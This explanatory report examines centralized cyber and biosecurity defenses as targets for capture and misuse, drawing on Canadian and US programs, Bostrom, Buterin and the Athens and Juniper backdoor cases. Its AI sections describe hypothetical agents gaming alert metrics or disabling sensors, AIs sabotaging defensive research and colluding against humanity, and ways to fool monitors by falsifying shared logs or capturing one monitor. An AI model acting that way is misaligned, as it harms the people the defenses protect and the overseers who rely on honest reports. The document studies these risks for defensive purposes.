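# Centralized Defensive Infrastructure as an Attack Surface and a Lever of Power

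## What centralized defense is and how it can turn against those it protects

A centralized defense is a protective system in which one organization or platform holds the data, supplies the software, makes the decisions or has the power to act on behalf of many others. Governments use such systems against cyberattacks and for biosurveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of health and environmental data to detect outbreaks early. A central system can find threats that no member would notice alone. But whoever controls it, lawfully or not, can also monitor, and sometimes shut down, what it protects.

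Canada has a well-documented example of centralized defense. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), uses one security operations center to defend almost every federal body. A security operations center is a team and its software that watch networks for attacks and respond to them. *Communications Security Establishment’s Network-Based Solutions and Related CS/IA Activities* gives a detailed public account. This review by the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent watchdog, covers August 2019 to June 2021.

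A physical tap on a network copies all traffic entering and leaving it and sends the copy to CSE, which can rebuild emails, files and browsing histories from it. Another agency, Shared Services Canada, runs the networks of about 90 federal bodies, so a single partnership gave CSE the traffic of all of them. Other sensors sit on individual computers and in cloud services. Analysts and automated tools search the collected data for signs of attack. Their findings go to Dynamic Defence, a system that blocks hostile addresses and domains without waiting for a human operator. NSIRA did not measure how well the system works, but it saw cases in which sensor data helped CSE respond to an attack. Shared Services Canada told the reviewers that it regarded the sensors as "black boxes". When something on the network behaved oddly, the agency's staff could not always tell quickly whether CSE had blocked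 it.

### Four things that can be central

Data are centralized when records from many members flow to one place. Software supply is centralized when all members run programs that one supplier writes and updates. Decisions are centralized when one body judges what counts as a threat, and the power to act is centralized when one body can block traffic or isolate a machine for all members. The Canadian network sensors are centralized in all four ways, with small exceptions. Departments can ask CSE to block particular addresses, and Shared Services Canada keeps its own firewalls.

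Other systems mix central and local control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a service called Protective DNS. Before a computer can open a website, it must look up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), and the service refuses lookups for destinations on its lists of malicious sites. Federal civilian agencies must use it for all their outbound lookups, according to CISA's *Encrypted DNS Implementation Guidance* (2024), so the power to block is central. Decisions about what to block are only partly central. CISA's *Protective DNS Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the lists combine commercial, government and agency-supplied intelligence, and its *Protective DNS FAQ* (2024) describes a web application that lets agencies manage blocking themselves. Both CISA and the agency can read the lookup logs, which show where a computer tried to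 go but not the text of an email, so the central store is much less detailed than the Canadian one.

Software can come from a central supplier even when everything else is local. Thousands of organizations, including several American agencies, ran SolarWinds Orion, a network management program, on their own machines and under their own administrators. In an attack that came to light in December 2020, Russian hackers corrupted an Orion update and used it to reach those customers. Sharing a supplier was enough to expose the victims, even though none had handed its data or decisions to a common center.

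One entity can still control a system that has many machines. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. The first is a technical condition in which a machine or cable is a single point of failure, a component whose loss or capture disables the whole system or turns it against those it protects. The second is a concentration of power in which only one entity, or a small group, can observe or control a function. (The programmer Vitalik Buterin draws a similar distinction between computers and their controllers in *What does decentralization really mean*, an essay reprinted by FEE.) Engineers address the first by adding spare machines, but this doesn't change who has control and may not even prevent an outage. Nottingham notes that large cloud companies keep many redundant machines but generally run them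 on a single codebase and manage them uniformly, so one mistake can bring them all down. This is common-mode failure, in which parts that look separate fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a model.

Nottingham is wary of decentralizing everything. Efforts to decentralize a system often just move control elsewhere, for instance into its governance or the code everyone runs, and many small systems may expose more weaknesses in total than one large one.

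### Capture and misuse by the owner

Capture means that an intruder, an insider or an AI takes control of a defensive system without its owners' authorization. An intruder who took over the Canadian center could read the copied traffic of some 90 federal bodies. An intruder who also reached the blocking system could cut departments off from addresses they need, or remove the rules that would have stopped the attack.

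The people lawfully in charge of a system can misuse it without breaking in, by using it for surveillance or coercion beyond its stated purpose. Nottingham calls the advantage they get from observing behavior a "panopticon effect", and the advantage they get from being able to shape or deny it a "chokepoint effect". The change can come slowly, through mission creep, the extension of a system to purposes beyond those for which it was approved. The boundary can be close to permitted use. Under CSE's rules, for example, foreign intelligence staff may use information that the cyber defenders have retained, provided that the use still serves to protect government systems or others that the government has designated as important. That is lawful and may well be sensible, but the limit on the data is a rule about purpose, so someone has to check that staff follow it.

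Capture and misuse differ in whether the person directing the system has the authority to do so. An employee who searches the stored emails for personal purposes has captured a small part of the system, while a minister who orders a search of the opposition's emails has misused it, even if every login was valid.

For that reason, a safeguard against one danger may do nothing about the other. Strong passwords, encryption and prompt security updates help ensure that only authorized people give orders, but they don't limit what those people can order. Canadian law guards against misuse by requiring the defense minister to authorize CSE's intrusive cyber defense work, an Intelligence Commissioner to approve the authorization, and NSIRA to review the work afterwards. These requirements don't stop a thief with an analyst's credentials, who would not seek authorization.

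Some measures protect against both intruders and overreaching officials. CSE's rules require it to delete most of the raw data it collects, and neither group can use deleted data. Other measures reduce one risk but increase the other. Secrecy about how the sensors work makes them harder to evade, but it also makes them harder for outsiders to check, as the remark about black boxes suggests. A switch that let each department disconnect itself would limit what the center could do to that department, but an intruder inside the department could use it to stop the center from monitoring it. Exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read communications or data that are otherwise protected, increases both risks, since officials may overuse it and intruders may find it.

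### Where AI comes in

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools and accounts, as well as producing text. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents pursue goals with little or no human oversight. A misaligned AI pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. The report's glossary lists two ways this can happen. Developers may specify an objective that only approximates what they want, or a system may learn a goal that fits its training data but apply it wrongly in new situations. In a hypothetical case, an agent scored on how few security alerts remain open might learn to close alerts unread or turn off a noisy sensor.

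Such a system could break into a central defense from outside, as a human hacker would, or it could start on the inside. Defenders who want an agent to investigate alerts and stop attacks have to give it accounts and permissions, and companies already sell agents for this work. If the agent then pursues its own ends, the defense has been captured by something its owners let in but whose conduct they never authorized. Login controls would not stop this, because there is no break-in. Canada's Dynamic Defence is a more limited kind of automation. It uses machine learning to recognize malicious patterns, such as computer-generated domain names, and responds with set measures like blocking an address, whereas an agent works out its own next step.

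### Why governments centralize anyway

The most obvious reason to centralize defense is that many of the organizations under attack cannot defend themselves. A town's water utility faces some of the same attackers as a ministry but may have no security staff. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, calls for defensive AI systems that detect and contain attacks, and argues that small utilities, schools and local governments will need validated tools and public infrastructure to benefit from them. CISA has moved in this direction with Protective DNS. When it first extended the service beyond the federal government, it offered it to infrastructure operators it considers "target rich, resource poor" (TechRadar, *The US government wants to offer better cybersecurity to major infrastructure firms*). Hospitals, schools and local utilities now use it, and it handles more than 3 billion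 lookups a day (GovCIO Media, *This CISA Program Blocked Over 1B Threats to Critical Networks*).

Attacks also cross the boundaries between organizations and between countries, which scatters the signs of a single campaign. SolarWinds, which exposed the danger of a common supplier, is also the American government's case for centralizing. Some agencies had noticed activity that later proved to be an early sign of the intrusion, but nobody had the data to connect one agency's observations with another's. CISA's *Securing Federal Networks* describes the response, which put more than 920,000 monitoring programs on the computers of 51 agencies and gave CISA standing access to search for intruders without giving notice. In a cross-border case in October 2025, a network of response teams in the Americas passed on a hacking group's claim that it could control the pumps and chlorine dosing of a municipal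 water plant in Quebec, and Canada's Cyber Centre worked with partners to reduce the risk. CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* describes the incident and records that sensors now protect systems in several provinces and all three northern territories.

The newest argument for centralized defense is speed. CSE warns that AI tools can shorten the time between when a software flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. Nouri wants defenses that respond "before humans even know something is wrong". A central team can push one fix or one block to every member at once, whereas ninety separate teams would each have to read the warning and act on it. British ministers reached a similar conclusion in January 2026. The UK Government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* set up a central unit with more than £210 million, and a minister told Parliament that departments must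 stop acting alone and defend "as one" (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 6th January 2026*, 2026).

The security benefit is harder to measure. The agencies publish very large numbers that are of little use for comparison. CISA credits Protective DNS with blocking 1.86 billion malicious connections since 2021. The Canadian center blocked an average of 6.6 billion potentially malicious actions a day in 2023–24, but that figure, from a government answer on openparliament.ca, includes routine scans. CSE's incident count is more informative. Of the 3,216 incidents it handled in the year to March 2026, the Cyber Centre itself identified 2,282, or 71 percent, and then notified the victim. Pooled monitoring evidently finds incidents that victims have not reported. Nobody knows how many of those victims would have noticed in time on their own, or how many attacks the center missed.

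The *International AI Safety Report* treats such systems as part of societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Bengio and colleagues see real promise in AI here because it can spot anomalies across large networks, classify malicious software and support the early detection of biological threats, and AI agents can find unknown software flaws in time for defenders to repair them. But they warn that attackers may also use tools that find these flaws, and that AI that makes society more legible to government by analyzing vast streams of data "could also enable surveillance and social control". They also found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI risks specifically.

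Resilience does not require a center, however. The report also lists offline backups and divided networks, which are both local measures, and it favors several layers of protection so that society does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Other designs aim to keep some of the benefits of pooling without putting everything in one place. In federated learning, several data holders train one model together by sharing model updates while keeping their records to themselves. Threshold cryptography splits a secret key among several holders, and a set number of them must cooperate to use it, so no single official or intruder can act alone.

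### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether centralization is worth its dangers. Arguments and models can show that a danger is possible, but not how often it occurs. Reports of break-ins show what intruders have done, but only in cases that someone noticed and chose to publish. Data on deployed systems show their scale and reach, but come mostly from the systems' owners. Statutes, court rulings and official reviews document how owners have used their powers, as far as secrecy permits; NSIRA's published review has many redactions. The Covid-19 pandemic provided something close to a natural experiment, because countries facing the same disease chose different designs for their contact-tracing apps, some storing data centrally and others on phones.

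Researchers have also measured how much worse detection gets when data are kept separate. A fair comparison needs both the share of real threats a detector catches and its false-alarm rate, the probability that it signals a threat when there is none. Cryptographers can prove that a participant learns nothing beyond a stated result, if their assumptions hold. Tests of AI agents and incidents involving them are the most recent evidence and the most directly relevant to misaligned AI.

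Most of the remaining evidence concerns human attackers and governments, so applying it to AI requires an inference, which is stronger in some places than in others. A stolen administrator's account gives the same powers to whoever holds it, so past break-ins are good evidence of what an AI could reach. They are weaker evidence of what it would do next, because human intruders tire, work in limited numbers and can be afraid of arrest, and the penalties that restrain a dishonest official would not obviously restrain software.

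## Arguments and models for and against central defense

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching case for central defense in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argues that some future invention could be so destructive and so easy to use that civilization would survive only if governments could watch everyone. Vitalik Buterin argued in 2025 that a powerful AI could take over such defenses and attack with them. Neither has data to settle the matter, but a short calculation shows that much depends on whether many separate defenses would really fail independently, which both leave partly open.

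### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an imagined 1933 in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could not keep the secret for long, because other physicists would discover it too, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal. Even if nearly everyone behaved well, a few people would each destroy a city.

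The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

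Bostrom then looks for a solution by ruling out alternatives. Halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be catastrophic. Governments can slow dangerous research and speed up protective research, but that fails if protective technology is much harder to develop than destructive technology. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die.

Reducing the number of people willing to devastate civilization helps only a little. Nobody knows in advance how many willing attackers a new weapon would need to do it. It might be one or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers therefore helps only if the original number was enough and half of it is not. He estimates that this would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

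That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. As an example of such policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the feeds and passes suspicious ones to officers, who can send a drone or a police unit. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. It is an extreme form of centralized defense because it combines data, decisions and the power to act.

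The argument for surveillance is narrower than the vignette suggests, because it applies mainly to weapons that individuals or small groups can use. If the danger is instead that states gain from striking first, watching citizens does little, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could even make wars between states worse. He proposes global governance for that danger.

He spends little time on the drawbacks, which he considers well known. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. A world government would be a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured it, the regime might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way.

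Waiting until the danger is obvious could leave too little time to build a surveillance system, which takes years, because the recipe for a weapon might appear online with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. Designers could also require several independent parties to approve each use and show officials only what they need, an approach related to Michael Nielsen's and Eric Drexler's proposals for limited surveillance. Bostrom doesn't claim that this would work in practice. He says that the hypothesis gives governments a reason to build such a system, and that the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis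 is true, but he doesn't conclude that they should build it, all things considered.

That probability is very uncertain. Bostrom calls the question open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, judged that AI did not yet seem to let small groups seriously threaten a society's survival, but warned that this might reflect only the current state of technology. They were not satisfied with a distributed system of rapid countermeasures against chemical and biological weapons, because governments have been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never arrive. Nor were they satisfied with denying attackers access to dangerous capabilities, because the safeguards on AI models are brittle and foreign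 developers can release what they like.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as given. He argues that totalitarian control may itself drive people into it, so a system built to catch would-be destroyers could create more of them. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. By Bostrom's own reasoning, doubling the residual would increase the risk only modestly, so the effect would have to be very large for this objection alone to defeat his argument. Ćirković would rather have researchers map possible technologies so that societies can find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them.

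A more basic problem is that Bostrom leaves how the system itself could fail for a later, fuller evaluation. In his vignette, software selects which of billions of feeds a human officer sees. An AI that controlled this software could hide its allies' preparations and report its opponents as suspects.

### Buterin's case for armor

Buterin takes up that danger in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the world, secretly infects most people with engineered diseases in 2030 and then triggers the diseases with a chemical spray. Buterin accepts the scenario's fast pace for the sake of argument, but objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from it. He argues that a world that can cure aging by 2029, as the scenario has it, should also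 be able to put sensors and air filters in its buildings by 2030.

He roughly estimates that cleaner air might reduce disease transmission fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected might reduce it threefold, and modestly stronger immunity might reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles from spreading. The factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. But the defense need not be perfect, because a high probability that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

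Buterin sets three preconditions for success:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack the defenses of every other country, city or security zone at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to work on defense.

On the first, he thinks governments might all come to depend on one company, such as the data-analysis firm Palantir, or might combine local development with open-source technology. He says he is more optimistic about the second than most security experts are. Attackers benefit at first from AI that finds software flaws, but once everyone has such tools, developers can find the flaws before they release the code. For the third, he wants a less uniform media landscape and personal AI systems that run on people's own devices and warn them of manipulation.

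From this Buterin concludes that defense in general should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". The first approach makes attacks less harmful whoever launches them, while the second requires someone to watch for attackers everywhere. He thinks a powerful AI could easily subvert top-down defenses and turn them into weapons. He still favors some central coordination, including a treaty to regulate the most advanced computing hardware. He calls his arguments speculative and says they are stronger if powerful AI takes longer to arrive.

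The rule combines two separate choices, whether to use armor or hunting and whether to organize the defense centrally or locally. Armor can come from a center, as when one factory makes a country's vaccines or one agency blocks malicious websites for everybody, and hunting can be local, as when each town has its own police. A defense is more dangerous to capture when one controller can see or do more through it. For example, the maker of an air filter has little power over the people who breathe through it if the filter works without a network connection, and more if it accepts remote updates.

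### Who builds the armor

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that protecting potential victims directly is better than finding attackers when a society can choose, but he says that sometimes it cannot. Societies deal with murder by finding murderers, for example, because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible. He would decide case by case, and for superintelligence he thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are well behaved. The murder analogy supports keeping some efforts to find attackers, but it gives less support to centralizing, since many countries police murder through local forces. Kokotajlo also does not want a single dominant AI. He prefers international regulation, which he thinks could work even if attack generally beats defense.

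His stronger objection is that the only superintelligent systems in *AI 2027* are misaligned. They would be designing the protective devices, so they could sabotage any that threatened their plans. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, similarly argues in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post that if all the best AIs are allied and one defensive technology would block their takeover, they can fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski adds that having more companies might not help, because even hundreds of them would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

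Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, answers that an AI that sabotages defensive work risks getting caught. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Davidson doubts that a company would go to this trouble, and he is unsure how much it would help. Kokotajlo replies that people would disagree about what an omission meant. An AI could run impressive defensive projects in public, leave out the few that would stop it, and never give its overseers enough evidence to agree that it was hostile. When another participant, Lukas Finnveden, suggested that pressure from a whole company would be hard to resist, Kokotajlo agreed that a staff united in distrust would make a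 difference. He doesn't expect that to happen, because in his scenario the company's leaders trust their AI.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how far a friendly AI can fall behind a hostile rival without losing. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lag would be too long. Davidson thinks it may be tolerable, because taking over and building a physical defense would each take years. He sees this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI development into one project, since with separate projects, a laboratory that had solved alignment could protect people from others that had not. Finnveden warns that if there were several AI systems and all were misaligned, they would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

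On this evidence, Buterin is right that a central defense can be turned against the people it protects, but his alternative needs at least one capable builder of defenses that the attacker does not control. Ten national programs that all rely on the same AI to write their software and check their designs do not meet that condition.

### One hub or ten local defenses

Suppose a country can protect itself with one hub or with ten equal regional defenses. The numbers are invented to show how the risks combine. The hub has a 1 percent chance of being captured each year. The regional defenses have smaller staffs and weaker security, so each has a 10 percent chance, independently of the others. The country suffers a national loss if an attacker holds the hub or at least six of the ten regions.

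On average, an attacker captures 1 percent of the country's defenses each year under the hub and 10 percent under the regional design, so the hub is ten times safer by that measure. But national loss is more likely under the hub. Under the regional design, the chance that exactly six regions fall in a year is 210 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.014 percent, where 210 is the number of ways to choose six regions from ten. Adding the chances for seven through ten regions raises the total to about 0.015 percent, or one year in 6,800, compared with one year in 100 for the hub.

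So a country that mainly wants to limit everyday losses should prefer the hub, and one that mainly fears total loss should prefer the regions. Both priorities are rational. A ministry that deals with frequent ransomware attacks might have the first, while Buterin's position is closer to the second.

Suppose the ten regions share a component, such as a program they all run, and a failure in it would give an attacker control of all ten. If that component has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance of national loss rises to 1.015 percent, slightly above the hub's 1 percent, and the regional design loses its advantage. The hub may use the same component, however. If its 1 percent didn't already include that risk, its total would rise to about 2 percent. National loss would then be about twice as likely with the hub as with the regions, down from 68 times as likely without the shared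 component.

An attacker can make the regions fail together even if they share no software. Suppose an exceptionally capable attacker appears in one year out of twenty and has a 60 percent chance of capturing each region, while in other years the chance is about 7.4 percent. Each region's average risk is still 10 percent, but the chance of national loss is 3.2 percent, three times the hub's. An AI that could attack every region at once with the same skill would have this effect.

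| Design | Average share captured per year | Chance of national loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| One hub | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent regions | 10% | 0.015% |
| Ten regions with a shared component | 10.9% | 1.015% |
| Ten regions facing an occasional very strong attacker | 10% | 3.2% |

The result also depends on how many regions must fail to cause national loss. With independent regions and a threshold of five, the chance of national loss is 0.16 percent. If a country's electricity fails everywhere once four regions lose power, the chance is 1.3 percent, which is higher than with the hub, so having ten control rooms gives it no protection. Poor local security can also make the hub the safer choice. If the threshold stays at six but each region's annual risk rises above about 22 percent, the hub is safer by both measures.

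The calculation is different for secrets, because a single breach is enough to expose them. If each of the ten regions holds a full copy of the national data, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and any breach exposes everything. If each region holds only its own tenth, the chance of a breach is still 65 percent, but each breach exposes only a tenth of the data. With the hub, the chance of a breach is 1 percent, and a breach exposes everything. Copying data to many places protects it against loss but makes it much easier to steal. A country that decentralizes for privacy therefore has to divide the data, because copying it would be worse than keeping it in the hub.

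The same reasoning applies to misuse by the owner, with a dishonest director in place of a thief. Ten directors are a safeguard only if each can refuse improper orders independently. If one minister appoints and dismisses all ten, the minister is the shared component.

### Monocultures

Security researchers made a version of this argument long before the current debate about AI. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that the dominance of Microsoft's software endangered security. When almost every computer runs the same operating system, an attack that works on one works on nearly all. *The Cost of Principle* (2003), a commentary, quotes the researchers' fear that an attacker could disrupt critical infrastructure "in a single blow" and notes their concern that Microsoft could use the security threat to tie customers more closely to its products.

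Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report appeared. In March 2006, Microsoft announced that it would add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Geer felt vindicated, though he thought the underlying risk was unchanged. A supplier can make copies of a program differ enough that one attack no longer works on all of them, but the supplier still controls the updates for every copy.

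Concentration may also raise the chance of an attack. A Lawfare essay on critical infrastructure argues that the internet's designers made it resistant to random faults but not to targeted ones, and that monocultures make targeted faults worse. Spare machines, for example, protect a hub from a burst pipe but do little against someone who wants to attack that hub in particular. Geer, Jardine and Leverett argue in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* that cyber risk moves toward the major hubs as the internet becomes more concentrated. If so, the hub's 1 percent risk rises as more members join and it becomes a more valuable target. A little-known regional defense might be safer than its small budget suggests, at least until AI makes it easy to attack everyone.

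### Monitors with the same blind spot

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, extend the monoculture argument to AI agents and to the systems that monitor them. Both are researchers in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in their own names. Their basic result concerns several monitors that each take a noisy reading of the same agent. Let every monitor's error have variance σ², a measure of how far its readings scatter, and let r be the correlation between any two monitors' errors. The average of N readings then has an error variance of

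σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance shrinks toward zero as N grows. If r is positive, the variance never falls below rσ², however many monitors the defender uses. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, five monitors reduce the variance about as much as 2.3 independent ones would, and a hundred reduce it about as much as 3.3 would.

The correlation can come simply from a shared data source. If five monitors all read the same audit log, an attacker can deceive all of them by falsifying it. The remedy is to have the monitors observe the agent in different ways. Staggering their checks shortens the gaps between them but does not remove a bias present at every check.

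An error shared by monitors slows detection, but detection becomes impossible when no monitor observes the relevant fact. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, a coding agent's monitors count destructive operations but never record their targets. The agent could switch from deleting scratch files to deleting the main code base at the same rate, and adding more monitors of the same kind would not reveal the change.

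Their results partly support a centralized architecture. Detection works best when all the readings are combined, and a network in which monitors share readings only with their neighbors can generally only approximate this. But the monitors can get the full benefit by broadcasting their readings to one another. Detection is therefore a reason to pool data, but it does not require a single body with the power to act on them.

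If a system pools its monitors' reports by averaging them, an attacker who captures one monitor can move the result as far as they like. Taking the median instead protects the result as long as fewer than half the monitors are compromised, but in the model this makes detection take about 57 percent longer.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot prevent irreversible acts and that only removing the agent's ability to act can. A trading firm, for instance, blocks oversized orders before they reach the exchange, because nobody can undo a completed trade. This supports Buterin's preference for armor, though the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions that the act is instantaneous and that monitoring does not change its likelihood. A compulsory delay before the act takes effect would give monitors time to intervene.

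They also find that organizations left to themselves spend too little on prevention, because each ignores the harm its own compromise would do to others. This supports central rules. A regulator can require ten utilities to use different suppliers without itself holding their data or a key to their systems.

### Inputs without measurements

Nobody has measured the annual probability that an attacker captures a national defensive hub, and the data would be hard to get. Even with complete records for 30 countries over ten years, researchers would expect only three captures if the rate were 1 percent a year. If they found three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, a range wide enough to reverse many comparisons with local defenses. Real records would also miss any captures that the owner never noticed or chose to conceal.

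The risk from shared components is even harder to estimate. The ten regions remain ten times safer than the hub against national loss only if the shared component's annual chance of failure is below about 0.085 percent. Showing this from experience alone would take some 3,500 years of operation without a failure, added up across all comparable components. Some shared vendors have already failed, which shows that the probability is above zero but not how large it is.

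Other missing inputs include how many regions a country can lose before the rest stop working, and how strongly attackers respond to a bigger prize. No one knows the size of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, or how often Davidson's comparison of lists would expose an AI that was holding back. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative values throughout and call calibration the central open problem. They use simulations to check the mathematics, not to estimate the risk of any deployed system.

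Correlation is the easiest of these quantities to study, because researchers can run the same inputs through several detectors and see whether they fail together. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system that combines several detectors of AI-generated images. Three of its detection models use the same step to select parts of an image, and when that step fails on an oddly shaped image, all three return no result. Errors were more independent between models with different architectures than between differently trained versions of one architecture. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), eight detectors of AI-written text all tended to flag typical, formal human writing as machine-made, and no combination of them removed this tendency. Adjusting the detectors for one group of writers reduced that group's false-alarm rate from 68 to 42 percent, but such adjustments could raise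 another group's rate to as much as 80 percent. No one appears to have published a comparable test of the security systems that protect governments.

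## Break-ins through access built for governments

Many countries require phone companies to build in a way for police and intelligence agencies to listen to calls. This is the oldest form of exceptional access, and intruders have exploited it. Three cases are documented well enough to examine closely, though in two of them the access mechanism's role is less clear than popular accounts suggest.

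### How a phone company taps a call

In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires carriers to build their networks so they can be wiretapped, as Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024) explains. European carriers follow similar technical standards. An agency sends the carrier a court order or warrant, and an authorized employee enters the target's number into a management system. That system flags the number on the switches, the computers that route calls. Whenever the target makes or receives a call, the switch sends a record of it, along with a copy of the audio if the order allows, to a delivery system, which forwards them to the agency without the target noticing.

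Whoever controls the management system can tap any customer remotely because it reaches every switch, whereas tapping an old copper line required attaching wires to it. Engineers also hide taps from targets and most of the carrier's staff, so illegal taps are hard to notice too. The list of current targets is itself valuable, because a foreign intelligence service that reads it learns which of its agents the police have found.

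### Athens, 2004 and 2005

*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) gives the fullest technical account of the first case. In 2003, a software upgrade to Vodafone Greece's Ericsson switches added the part of Ericsson's interception system that copies calls inside the switch. Vodafone had not bought the other part, the management program that sets up and logs taps. Its switches could therefore copy any call, but the company had no log to compare with the taps actually running.

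By August 2004, the month of the Athens Olympics, someone had installed about 6,500 lines of hidden code in the switches. The code used the copying function directly and sent the audio to 14 prepaid mobile phones. Its list of roughly a hundred targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers, the mayor of Athens and an employee of the US embassy. It also altered the commands technicians would have used to look for it.

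The taps ran for about seven months. In January 2005 the intruders updated their code, which stopped some customers' text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the code in March. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed before the police could investigate, and the 14 phones went dead. Vodafone later lost access logs in a server upgrade and discarded visitor records under its normal retention policy, so investigators could not determine who had entered.

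Engineers recovered the code and saw it operate the interception function, so the role of the access mechanism is firmly established. It is less clear who ran the operation. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant in 2015 for a former American embassy official, and the journalist James Bamford reported that US intelligence was behind the taps, but no trial has tested either claim. The idea that the taps required the built-in function is also only an inference. People with that much control over a switch could perhaps have written their own code to copy calls, though it would have been longer and easier to detect. The work needed rare skills because Ericsson's switches ran on a programming language that few outsiders knew. AI systems that can read and write obscure code make that a weaker barrier than it was in 2004.

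### Juniper's firewalls, 2012 to 2015

In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the software of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and governments used these devices to encrypt traffic between their offices. One part of the code was a secret password that let anyone who knew it log in as an administrator, and the other let an eavesdropper decrypt the traffic.

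The second depended on a random number generator called Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had helped to make a federal standard. Encryption needs unpredictable numbers, and Dual EC produces them from a secret internal state, s, and two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying Q by s gives a point from which the generator takes its output, and multiplying P by s gives the next state. Someone who chose the points so that P = eQ, and kept the number e, could predict the output, which looks nearly random to anyone without e. They would take one output, try about 65,000 possibilities to recover the full point sQ, and multiply it by e. The result is e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, which is the next state. From then on they could predict every number the generator will produce, including encryption keys.

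In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway and colleagues (2016) reverse-engineered ScreenOS to see whether the attack would work in practice. Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008 with its own choice of Q, and had said in 2013 that a second generator scrambled the output, which would have blocked the attack. The researchers found that a programming error kept the second generator from running. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another, which stayed in new versions of the software for about three years. When the researchers put their own Q into a real device, they could decrypt a single session just by listening to it.

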